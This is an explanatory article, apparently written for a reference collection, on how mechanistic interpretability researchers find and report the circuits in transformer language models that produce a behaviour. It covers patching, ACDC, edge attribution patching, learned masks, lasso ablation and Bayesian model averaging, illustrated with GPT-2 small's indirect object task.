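# One selected circuit or an average over many: how to report which parts of a neural network produce a behaviour

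## What a circuit is and how components are scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs. Researchers often pick a behaviour, such as completing a certain type of sentence correctly, and identify a small set of parts, called a circuit, that they claim produces it. Quite different sets can pass the same tests, so researchers disagree about whether to publish one circuit or a summary of many. The disagreement depends on details of how they define and score candidate circuits. Most of this work concerns the transformer, the dominant architecture of current language models.

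### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a raw score, a logit, for every token that might come next. A last step converts the logits into probabilities. In between, each position in the text carries a long vector of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this vector the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds a result back in, so that at any depth the stream is a plain sum. In the notation of a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer ℓ is

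h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum over layers k = 1, …, ℓ of (Attn(k) + MLP(k)).

Here h(0) is the vector that represents the input token, and Attn(k) and MLP(k) are the contributions of layer k's two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) applies the same non-linear transformation at each position separately.

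Because the contributions add up, an analyst can single out what one head wrote into the stream, and can treat any earlier component as directly connected to any later one, even with many layers between them. This gives a computation graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge from one component to another wherever the second reads what the first wrote. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters that is still the field's usual test case, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 heads in all. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small at the level of detail it uses.

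A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, made up of the nodes and edges that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. Researchers choose how fine the graph should be, because the network doesn't determine this. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) lets the user take whole attention heads or single neurons as nodes. Other researchers use features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a concept. Two analysts who draw the graph differently cannot return the same circuit, even if they agree about everything else.

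### The running example: indirect object identification

The most studied case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. One simple way to get this answer is to list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

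They measured the behaviour mainly by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The probability of the right name averaged only 49%, since many other words could follow "to", but the logit difference compares only the two names. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the measure because it can detect components that push against the right answer.

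The method also needs a contrasting input, a sentence as close as possible to the original but without the information the behaviour depends on. Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The grammar is unchanged, but no name repeats, so there is no longer one right answer.

Other contrasts trace different information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe several for this task. If Mary rather than John does the giving, the comparison traces both the identity of the indirect object and its position in the sentence. If the two names at the start are also reversed, the indirect object becomes John but still stands first, so the comparison traces identity alone. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability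 methods, say that the contrasting input largely defines the task.

### Ablation and activation patching

Analysts test whether a head matters by ablation, which means removing the head's contribution and observing how the output changes. Later layers still read from the residual stream, so the analyst has to replace the head's contribution with something else.

The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, which zeroing also removes. Mean ablation instead replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of sentences. This erases whatever varies across the set, such as which name the head was passing on, and keeps whatever is constant. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would preserve the information that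 a name is repeated. That repetition is the clue to the answer, so Wang and colleagues averaged over the three-name sentences instead.

Activation patching replaces the head's output with the one it has on a particular contrasting input. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, break it down into three passes through the network, which for one head in the running example go as follows:

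1. Run the network on the Mary and John sentence, save the output of every component, and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the three-name sentence and save those outputs too.
3. Run it on the Mary and John sentence again, but overwrite the chosen head's output with the one saved in step 2. Let everything downstream recompute, and record the new logit difference.

If the logit difference falls, the head was carrying information that differs between the two sentences and affects the answer. Patching does not change what the sentences share. Heimersheim and Nanda show how precise this can be with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the prompt finds those that deal with the language.

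One can also patch the other way, starting from the contrasting sentence and restoring one component at a time to its original value. Two sound experiments on the same network can therefore flag different components, because corrupting tests whether a component is necessary and restoring tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose a later component C responds only when both A and B send their signal. Corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, so the first experiment finds both. Restoring just one of them achieves nothing while the other is still corrupted, so the second experiment finds neither. If C needs only one of the two signals, the second experiment finds both and the first finds neither, because either signal is enough to produce the behaviour.

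A patch can also apply to an edge, the connection between two components. Overwriting a head's output changes what every later component reads from that head. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that edge patching changes only what one chosen component reads from the head.

### From a single effect to a score

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put the result of such an experiment into a formula. Let x be the original input, x′ the contrasting one, and Y the output measure, here the logit difference. The importance score of a component e on this pair is

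S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e patched from x′) − Y(x, with e left alone).

If the logit difference is 3.5 in the untouched run and 1.5 in the patched run, the head scores −2. A negative score means that the head was helping the right answer along, and a positive score that it was working against it. Both occur in practice. When Wang and colleagues patched the direct routes from single heads to the output, three heads produced a large drop in the logit difference and two produced a large rise. (Many discovery methods patch in the restoring direction, in which case helpful components get positive scores.)

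S(e, x, x′) is the score for one pair of sentences, but a claim about a behaviour covers all such pairs. The population score μ(e) is the mean of S(e, x, x′) over the whole distribution of pairs that represents the behaviour. Researchers can't run the model on the whole distribution, so they estimate μ(e) by the mean over a finite dataset. For example, three pairs with scores of −2.0, −1.4 and −0.2 give an estimate of −1.2.

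The mean hides how much a component's score varies between inputs. A head that scores −1.2 on every sentence has the same population score as one that scores −3.6 on a third of the sentences and 0 on the rest. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat importance as a random variable that depends on the pair of inputs, rather than a fixed property of the component.

### Discovery as three steps

They describe circuit discovery as a pipeline that scores every component on each input, averages the scores over a dataset, and applies a selection rule to turn the averages into one subgraph. The analyst makes decisions at each step.

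To score components, the analyst must choose the granularity of the graph and a replacement value for the patched component. The analyst must also decide whether to patch nodes, edges or whole paths, at which token positions, in which direction, and whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues, who list these six choices, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two matched on all six. According to Méloux and colleagues, exact scoring takes two passes through the network per edge per input, or 6.4 million passes for 32,000 edges and 100 sentences. Most recent methods therefore approximate the scores from gradients.

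Analysts usually aggregate scores by taking the mean, though they could also take the median. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, object that averaging over a dataset treats every example as an instance of the same computation, and that the standard workflow doesn't check whether this is true.

Selection needs a threshold. The analyst may keep every edge whose score exceeds a set value, or rank the edges and keep the smallest top group that reproduces enough of the network's behaviour, generally at least 80% on examples held back for testing. Some methods instead learn a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which components stay. In every case, a continuous quantity becomes a yes or a no. A threshold of 0.50 includes an edge that scores 0.51 and excludes one that scores 0.49, although a slightly different dataset might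 have reversed them. Small fluctuations in the scores can therefore cause large differences between circuits.

### Comparing a circuit with the network, and with other circuits

To run a circuit by itself, researchers ablate everything outside it. Faithfulness is the extent to which the network, restricted in this way, still behaves as it did. Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues both define it as

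faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full network) − m(empty)),

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means the network with every component ablated. If the full network reaches 3.5, the empty one 0.5 and the circuit 2.9, faithfulness is 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. The value can exceed 1, when the circuit outdoes the network, or fall below 0, when it does worse than nothing at all.

Definitions vary between papers, so their percentages are not always comparable. Wang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.46 out of 3.56 between network and circuit, and reported that their circuit achieved 87% of the network's performance. Their calculation does not use an empty baseline. Applied to the invented figures above, it would give 83% instead of 80%.

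Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers, so it compares answers instead of averages. If they differ on 30 of 200 sentences, the circuit error is 0.15. The standard is the network's answer, not the correct one, so where GPT-2 small wrongly answers "John", a circuit with zero error also answers "John".

The Jaccard overlap of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in either. Two circuits of 60 edges with 40 in common have 80 distinct edges between them, so their overlap is 40 / 80 = 0.5, even though each shares two thirds of its edges with the other. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) warn in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that overlap is no substitute for faithfulness, because the number of edges two circuits share does not show how well either one reproduces the network.

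### Why nobody checks every subset

Even with a good measure of faithfulness, testing every candidate subset and keeping the best is feasible only when there are very few components. Each component is either in or out, so n components give 2 to the power n subsets. Three heads give 8. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small give about 2.2 × 10^43, and a machine that tested a billion subsets a second would need about 7 × 10^26 years. For the 32,000 edges, the number of subsets has more than 9,600 digits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports 3,209 valid circuits from an exhaustive search of a sub-network with layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons.

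Practical methods take shortcuts, which can make them stop at a circuit larger than necessary. A common method starts from the full network and removes components one at a time, as long as what remains is still faithful. Hadad and colleagues show the problem with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and always outputs x2. It combines its components by exclusive-or, so two identical signals cancel. One component carries x2, and two others both carry x1. Together, these three give the right output because the two copies of x1 cancel, but removing any one of them makes the output wrong. A search that reaches these three components therefore stops there, although the component that carries x2 is enough alone. A different pair also works, with one component carrying x1 and the other carrying the exclusive-or of x1 and x2. This pair shares no component with the one-component circuit,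 and both of its components are needed.

Researchers have proposed four ways to report results in this situation. Most circuit studies publish one circuit, the subset that their selection rule returned. Model averaging gives every candidate subset a weight and reports weighted quantities, such as the total weight of the candidates that contain a given head. Méloux and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which circuit discovery outputs a probability distribution over circuits. A consensus circuit keeps only the edges that recur across repeated runs. These runs can use fresh samples of data, as Makou and colleagues recommend, or different settings, as in *CIRCUS* (2026). Rai and colleagues group the inputs before any averaging and report a separate circuit for each group.

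## Reporting one selected circuit

In most circuit studies, researchers present one diagram of the heads, MLP layers and edges that a selection rule kept, and explain what each part does. They have practical reasons for reporting a single circuit, and some of those reasons hold even if other circuits would pass the same tests.

### The case for a single circuit

One reason to report a single circuit is that a person can study a few dozen edges but not 32,000. Conmy and colleagues ran an automated search on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The search kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. In their account of the field's workflow, researchers first isolate the subgraph, then form and test hypotheses about what each node does. Those later steps need a fixed set of parts, which a table of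 32,000 weights doesn't provide.

The advantage shrinks in larger models. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) found a circuit in CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. Although the circuit used only 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges (less than 0.03%), they analysed just a small region of it and said that interpreting it fully was still a challenge.

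A named circuit also makes predictions that an experiment can contradict. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, tests three: removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour, a random subgraph of the same size should fail to reproduce it, and the circuit should contain the components that earlier human analysis identified. One of Khadka's circuits is for GPT-2 small's continuation of "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". This circuit has 628 edges, passed the first two tests, and contained all seven known components.

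In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a riskier test by checking their selection on data they had not used to make it. They picked five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B using GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Setting those heads to zero cut accuracy by about 41 percentage points on GSM8K and about 60 on a separate arithmetic dataset, while general language benchmarks lost about 1 point. Either of the last two results could have contradicted the selection. A weighted summary gives a vaguer prediction. If a head appears in candidates that hold 40% of the total weight, it is unclear what removing it should do.

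Editing a model requires committing to one set of weights, however uncertain the scores are, because an editor either changes a weight or leaves it alone. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, looked for the weight changes that make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse requests. Restoring 1% of its weights to their values in the base model, the version before instruction training, removed the refusals while preserving the model's other capabilities. Auditors who want to inspect the parts behind a behaviour face a similar choice.

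People who accept that several circuits may be valid can still defend reporting just one on pragmatic grounds. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes this defence, although its own experiments on small networks found many valid circuits. The defence draws on the philosophers of science Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, and holds that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it serves its purpose, such as predicting what the network will do or letting someone control it. The paper's example is a dispute over interventions that may activate dormant pathways. Critics said that explanations built on such interventions misrepresent the mechanism normally at work. Defenders of the method replied, among other things, that its explanations still let them predict and manipulate the network.

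This defence covers many uses of a circuit. For example, an edit that works will still work if a second valid circuit exists. But the defence does not support the claim that GPT-2 small finds the indirect object using only these heads. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found nearly disjoint circuits for the same task, and they regard each one as causally relevant but as one valid realisation among many. Choosing the smallest candidate doesn't restore uniqueness either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* questions whether one additional node should rule out an entirely different explanation, and in its experiments sparsity could not single out one candidate.

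Even a pragmatist needs to know about the other circuits when disabling one to stop a behaviour, because another part of the network may still be able to produce it. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found attention heads that stay largely inactive until an analyst ablates the main ones, and then perform much of their function.

The earlier example, in which component C needs only one of the signals from A and B, shows how the selection methods treat this redundancy. Both signals are 1 on the original sentence and 0 on the contrasting one, and C outputs their sum, capped at 1. A good selection rule should keep at least one of the two edges, because the network needs one.

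### Greedy removal

The first widely used automated method was ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. It compares predictions by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two are identical. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph and order the components from the output back to the input.
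2. At each component, patch the incoming edges from the contrasting input, one at a time.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full network's predictions and those of the reduced graph. If it has risen by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
4. When every component has had its turn, return the edges that remain.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.10. Removing one edge raises the divergence to 0.12, and the removal stands because the rise is only 0.02. Removing the next edge would raise it to 0.20, a rise of 0.08, so that edge stays. The threshold applies to each step separately, so a hundred deletions that each add 0.02 would together add 2.

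The analyst therefore controls the circuit's size only indirectly. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit, and researchers usually try several values. The running time grows in proportion to the number of edges, since each edge needs its own test. Bhaskar and colleagues measured a running time of more than five hours for 200 sentences of the indirect object task on one modern graphics processor.

ACDC tests each edge in a graph from which it has already removed others, so it registers some interactions, but the result depends on the order of testing. In the example, if it tests the edge from A first, C still outputs 1, so ACDC removes that edge. It then keeps the edge from B because C now depends on it. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Conmy and colleagues noticed one case in their experiments where the order affected the result. They also found the method sensitive to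 the choice of contrasting data. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly with contrasting inputs, but replacing activations with zeros instead let it recover the circuits perfectly at any positive threshold.

Khadka's method, a recent relative of ACDC, uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that removes edges in batches of up to 30 or cuts every remaining edge out of a component. The reward rises as edges are removed and falls steeply once faithfulness drops below a target. When choosing a batch, the policy rescores the remaining edges after each pick, so it can learn not to cut two edges together when only their joint removal matters. Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours and applied it without further training to seven new ones, where it found circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges. Khadka reports that it does not yet match a fresh search for each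 behaviour on circuit size or computation required.

### Scoring and ranking

A gradient can replace the thousands of separate tests with an estimate. It says how fast the output measure would change if one activation changed slightly. Multiplying this rate by the distance the activation would actually move gives

estimated effect = (value on the contrasting input − value on the original input) × gradient at the original input.

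This is a linear approximation of activation patching. One backward pass gives the gradients for all edges, so the whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025). *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) turned it into a discovery method called edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge, sorts the edges by the absolute value of that effect, and keeps the top k. The analyst sets the circuit's size by choosing k. EAP cannot use KL divergence as its measure, because the divergence between the untouched network and itself is zero, which is the minimum, and every gradient is zero at a minimum.

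A straight-line estimate is unreliable where the response is flat. In the example, both signals are 1, so their sum is 2, well above C's limit, and a small change in either has no effect. EAP therefore gives both edges a score of zero and drops them, which removes C's contribution. Bhaskar and colleagues criticise EAP for scoring each edge without regard to which other edges are present.

Hanna and colleagues addressed the flat regions in 2024 with EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients. It moves the input gradually from the contrasting version to the original and averages the gradients along the way, whereas EAP measures the gradient only at the original input. In the example, both signals rise together from 0 to 1. C responds fully to each of them until they reach 0.5, and not at all after that. The average gradient is 0.5, so each edge scores −0.5, and the two scores add up to the true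 effect of removing both. Averaging over five evenly spaced points would give −0.4 each. Because all the components move together, the method can credit a redundant pair that EAP misses. However, it still returns one number per edge, and these numbers don't show that one of the two would be enough.

Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which makes EAP-IG five times slower than EAP. With one step, EAP-IG is the same as EAP. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on the greater-than task, and any number above two gave similarly high faithfulness. They also found that EAP-IG's scores did not closely match the effects of real patching, even though the circuits were faithful, so scores can be good enough for choosing edges and still be poor estimates of how much each edge matters.

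Which edges end up in a circuit depends on the selection rule as well as the scores. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) picks edges greedily by absolute score and uses binary search, between one edge and 5% of the graph, to find the smallest circuit that reaches 80% of the network's performance. Taking the top k edges can also leave pieces that don't connect to the input or the output. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared top-k selection with a greedy builder that preserves connections. On the indirect object task, the builder used the same scores but raised the area under EAP-IG's faithfulness curve by 0.81, a large effect from the selection rule alone.

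Ranking edges by the absolute value of their scores brings in edges that work against the right answer. This makes sense if the aim is to reproduce the network, but not if the aim is a circuit that performs well. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on an open competition between discovery methods, describes an entry that reserves a fixed share of places for the highest positive scores and fills the rest by absolute value. The team behind that entry also replaced greedy construction with integer linear programming, which optimises a whole set of yes-or-no choices together.

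### Learned masks

The third family treats selection as training. The network's own weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts only a mask. In Edge Pruning, the 2024 method of Bhaskar and colleagues, every edge from component j to component i has a mask value z(j,i) between 0 and 1, and component i receives

the sum over earlier components j of z(j,i) · y(j) + (1 − z(j,i)) · ỹ(j),

where y(j) is the output of j on the original input and ỹ(j) its output on the contrasting one. At z = 1 the edge is intact and at z = 0 it is fully patched. Training minimises the KL divergence from the full network plus a term that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, a cutoff such as 0.5 turns every mask value into a yes or a no. The target thus largely fixes the size, though Bhaskar and colleagues report that runs usually stop slightly short of it.

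Every mask value changes in the presence of all the others, so this family takes interactions into account during the search. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on the indirect object task with 30 sentence templates, at circuits that leave out 96.6% of the edges:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
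|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so at this size only Edge Pruning did better than chance. Its running time hardly grows with the data because the number of training steps was fixed. The comparison leaves out EAP-IG. On simpler tasks, the three methods were closer. Edge Pruning needs a lot of memory because each component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs. The CodeLlama-13B experiment used 32 high-end graphics processors.

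Researchers can also compare definite circuits with each other, as that experiment shows. Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit for prompts that give instructions and another, of 1,464 edges, for prompts that give worked examples. The two circuits share 653 edges, which is 62.7% of the instruction circuit, the smaller of the two, and gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.35. With only the shared edges, the model answered 72.5% of the instruction prompts correctly, compared with 82% for the full network. Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that the model relies largely on the same mechanism in both settings.

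#### From soft masks to hard choices

A characteristic failure of continuous masks is that training can end without selecting a circuit. In the example, mask values of 0.5 and 0.5 on the two edges keep C's output at 1 and incur the same penalty as values of 1 and 0, so training can settle on them. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes the general problem, in which edges converge to a convenient partial strength instead of being fully kept or removed.

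The usual remedy is to add randomness during training. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, proposed DiscoGP, which gives each edge (and, optionally, each of the network's weights) a learnable number l. At every training step it draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ( (l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ ).

The sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The temperature τ (unrelated to ACDC's threshold) controls how sharply it does so. At low temperatures, s is nearly always close to 0 or 1. If s exceeds 0.5, the edge stays for that step; otherwise it is removed. This is the Gumbel-sigmoid relaxation. The network runs with a mask of 0s and 1s, while the gradient passes through the smooth value s as if no rounding had happened.

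The random term follows a logistic distribution, so the probability that an edge stays is simply σ(l). An edge with l = 0 stays half the time, one with l = 3 about 95% of the time, and one with l = −3 about 5%. Training minimises

L = L_faith + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparse,

whose terms are:

- L_faith, the fidelity term, is the negative log-probability that the circuit assigns to the full network's own answer, summed over the examples.
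- L_complete runs the complement, meaning the network without the circuit, and penalises it for departing from an even guess among the possible answers.
- L_sparse is the average of σ(l), which is the expected share of edges that stay.

In the example, a circuit that keeps only the edge from B is faithful and small, but its complement still contains A and still works. The completeness term therefore favours keeping both edges, while the sparsity term favours dropping one. The analyst chooses between these outcomes by setting λ_c and λ_s, which also determine the circuit's size.

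*Optimal ablation for interpretability* instead uses a method called uniform gradient sampling. Each edge has a probability of staying, and every step samples a random set of the other edges. For the edge under study, the method draws a degree of partial ablation uniformly between 0 and 1 and measures the gradient there. The average gradient over that range equals the total change from no ablation to full ablation, so these samples estimate the effect of removing the edge completely, with little compute and across many combinations of the other edges. In the example, removing A has no effect in samples that contain B and a large effect in samples that don't. If B is present half the time, the method credits A with half of that large effect.

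The same paper proposes optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with a single constant chosen to keep the network's loss as low as possible. To find the constant, Mueller and colleagues start from the component's average activation and adjust it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. The constant doesn't depend on the input, so the method needs no contrasting sentence.

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, also do without contrasting sentences. They blend each component's activation h with random noise ε that has the same mean and variance as the activations in the batch:

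noisy activation = λ · h + (1 − λ) · ε.

They train all the values of λ together, using an objective with one term that keeps the final predictions close to the network's own and another that limits how much information passes through. This objective comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for finding the most compressed signal that still predicts a target. Components end up with a low λ if adding noise to them does little harm to the predictions, and the analyst keeps the k components with the highest λ. The method needs no contrasting inputs, which Bian and colleagues present as a saving in effort, but without them the analyst can't choose a contrast that isolates one kind of information.

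The newest of these methods, Matryoshka Attribution, published by Arora and colleagues in September 2026, drops the sparsity penalty and gives every component a score s. At each training step it draws a random budget k and sets each mask value to σ(s + c), choosing the constant c so that the mask values add up to k. The scores therefore have to work for both small and large circuits. Raising k can only raise each mask value, so every smaller circuit lies inside the larger ones. One training run ranks all the components, and the analyst picks a circuit size afterwards. Older mask methods need a new run for each size, which took about 50 times as much computation in the comparison by Arora and colleagues. After a single training step, Matryoshka Attribution's scores match, on average, a version of integrated gradients, and further training improves on that ranking.

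### Circuits and sheaves

ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning all evaluate a circuit with the rest of the network patched, so outputs from the contrasting sentence still reach the components inside the circuit. DiscoGP uses a stricter test, in which everything outside the circuit contributes zero. Chen, Jin and colleagues call a subgraph that passes this test a *sheaf*, meaning that it plays a causal part in the behaviour and can also produce it in isolation.

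The two tests can give very different results. Yu and colleagues took a circuit that ACDC had found for the indirect object task, with 2.45% of the edges, and ran it with the remaining edges set to zero. It gave the right name 51.6% of the time, which is about chance. A sheaf that DiscoGP found, with 2.03% of the edges and 1.79% of the weights, gave the right name every time.

Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to how little information patching removes. They measured the cosine similarity between what passes along each edge on the original sentence and on the contrasting one. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. On this task it averaged 0.996, and it fell to 0.597 when they replaced the contrasting sentence with an unrelated one. They think patched components still supply much of the information the circuit needs, so patching is too lenient a test.

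Others object to using zeros. Conmy and colleagues cite the argument that a zero takes the network away from any state it would reach in normal use, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros. A circuit found by patching also fails the zero test without being defective, because patching leaves in place whatever the two sentences share, and the circuit only has to account for the difference between them. A sheaf must supply the shared processing as well. This fits DiscoGP's result on the task, which kept every MLP layer and more attention heads in the early layers than Wang and colleagues' circuit has. A study should say whether it claims to identify the parts that carry the distinguishing information (a circuit) or the parts that can do the whole job alone (a sheaf).

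### Regression on random ablations

The fourth family treats the network as a black box and needs no gradients. The analyst ablates a random set of heads, records how well the network performs, and repeats this many times with different sets. A regression then works out which heads account for the losses. Bair and colleagues write the model as

y = β₀ + Φx + noise,

where y lists the accuracy in each run, β₀ is the accuracy of the intact network, and Φ is a table with a 1 wherever a run ablated a head and a 0 elsewhere. The unknown x holds one number per head, the change in accuracy that its removal causes. They estimate x with the lasso, which minimises

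(1/2M) · the sum of squared errors + λ · the sum of the absolute values of x,

where M is the number of runs. The second term makes every non-zero coefficient cost something, so most of them shrink to exactly zero. This makes it possible to estimate more coefficients than there are runs, provided that few heads really matter. The analyst then takes the k heads with the most negative coefficients.

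Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so finding and removing the most damaging head five times in a row takes 5,120 evaluations. Removing those five heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 55.4 points. The lasso needed only 100 evaluations to find five heads whose removal lowered it by 48.4 points. Bair and colleagues got steadier estimates when they balanced the masks so that every head was ablated about equally often. They settled on five heads because removing more added little, and on GSM8K removing just two lowered accuracy by 35 points. The other three are much less certain because, with 100 evaluations, on average only a third of the lasso's top five matched the top five from testing heads one at a time.

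The model assumes that effects add up and treats every interaction as noise. In the example with A and B, removing either one alone does nothing, so only runs that remove both give evidence of their effect. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-4B, using 200 masks that each ablated about 5% of the heads. If the masks are independent, a given pair of heads is ablated together in about 0.25% of them, an average of 0.5 masks out of 200, so the method would almost certainly miss a redundant pair.

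They call the additive fit a ranking heuristic, and they used the coefficients only to rank parts of the model's cache. This cache holds the stored results of attention that one copy of the model passed to another. When the receiving copy could also see the question, keeping the top 50 of 288 cache groups gave 87.6% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 60.5% for 50 random groups. With only 10 groups, the ranked and random choices did about equally well.

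Bair and colleagues tested whether modelling interactions would help by comparing their lasso method with ProxySPEX, which estimates them. With 300 evaluations over all 1,024 heads, the lasso found heads whose removal lowered the GSM8K score by 41.1 points. ProxySPEX, with 500 evaluations over only 96 heads, found heads whose removal lowered it by 41.9 points. Modelling interactions seems to add little here, although ProxySPEX ran on a tenth of the budget its developers had used in similar experiments.

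This method also doesn't find a complete circuit. When Bair and colleagues kept the selected heads and removed most of the others, the network performed poorly. The selected heads are necessary for the task but not sufficient, so they are more useful for disabling a skill than for explaining it.

### Which methods lead now

Learned masks perform best on the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. Arora and colleagues report that edge-level Matryoshka Attribution ranks first, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Researchers now use ACDC and plain EAP mainly as baselines, and EAP-IG is still the usual quick method.

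The score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so circuits that matched the network exactly at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected circuits push the output towards the right answer far more strongly than the network does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it, and they add a second measure based on how often the circuit gives the right answer.

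A different score on the same benchmark measures the distance from exact agreement, so 0 is the best result. The competition entry that used integer programming and discarded edges with unstable signs scored slightly better than EAP-IG on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small (0.02 against 0.03), but much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 (0.45 against 0.14). *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that this score penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the right answer.

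Arad and colleagues report that the best entry on the first score was an ensemble. It averaged the edge scores of four methods (three versions of EAP and a version of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores) and then selected a single circuit from the result. Averaging before selecting raised its score on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small to 2.43, against 1.85 for EAP-IG alone.

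## Weighting many candidate subsets

Even the ensemble in the competition returned a single circuit. Model averaging instead keeps every candidate subset and weights each according to how well it fits.

Weighting is most clearly useful when two candidates are nearly tied. Suppose one circuit has a loss of 0.0200 and another, made of different heads, has a loss of 0.0201. A selection rule returns only the first, and readers of the resulting diagram can't tell how close the second was. Weights of 0.501 and 0.499 would show that the two were almost equal. If a slightly different dataset reversed their order, the weights would barely change, whereas the selected circuit would change completely.

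Geneticists face the same problem when they work out which genes regulate which others. Han, Vo and Brown (2025) object in *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* that gradient-based methods return a single best graph, although several different graphs may be nearly as good. A laboratory deciding which interaction to test next needs to know how confident it can be in each edge.

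### Bayesian model averaging

Statisticians developed model averaging for regression, where the analyst predicts an outcome y from some of the available variables and every subset of variables is a candidate model. Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal predictive model selection*, who cite a 1999 paper by Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues for the method, set out the formulas. Each model M starts with a prior probability P(M), which the analyst chooses before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem then gives its posterior probability:

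P(M | y) = P(M) · m(y | M) / the sum over all models M′ of P(M′) · m(y | M′).

Here m(y | M) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that M assigned to the observed data, averaged over all the values its coefficients might take. The model-averaged prediction is

ȳ = the sum over all models M of P(M | y) · ŷ(M),

where ŷ(M) is the prediction of model M. If the posterior is right, no other prediction has a lower expected squared error.

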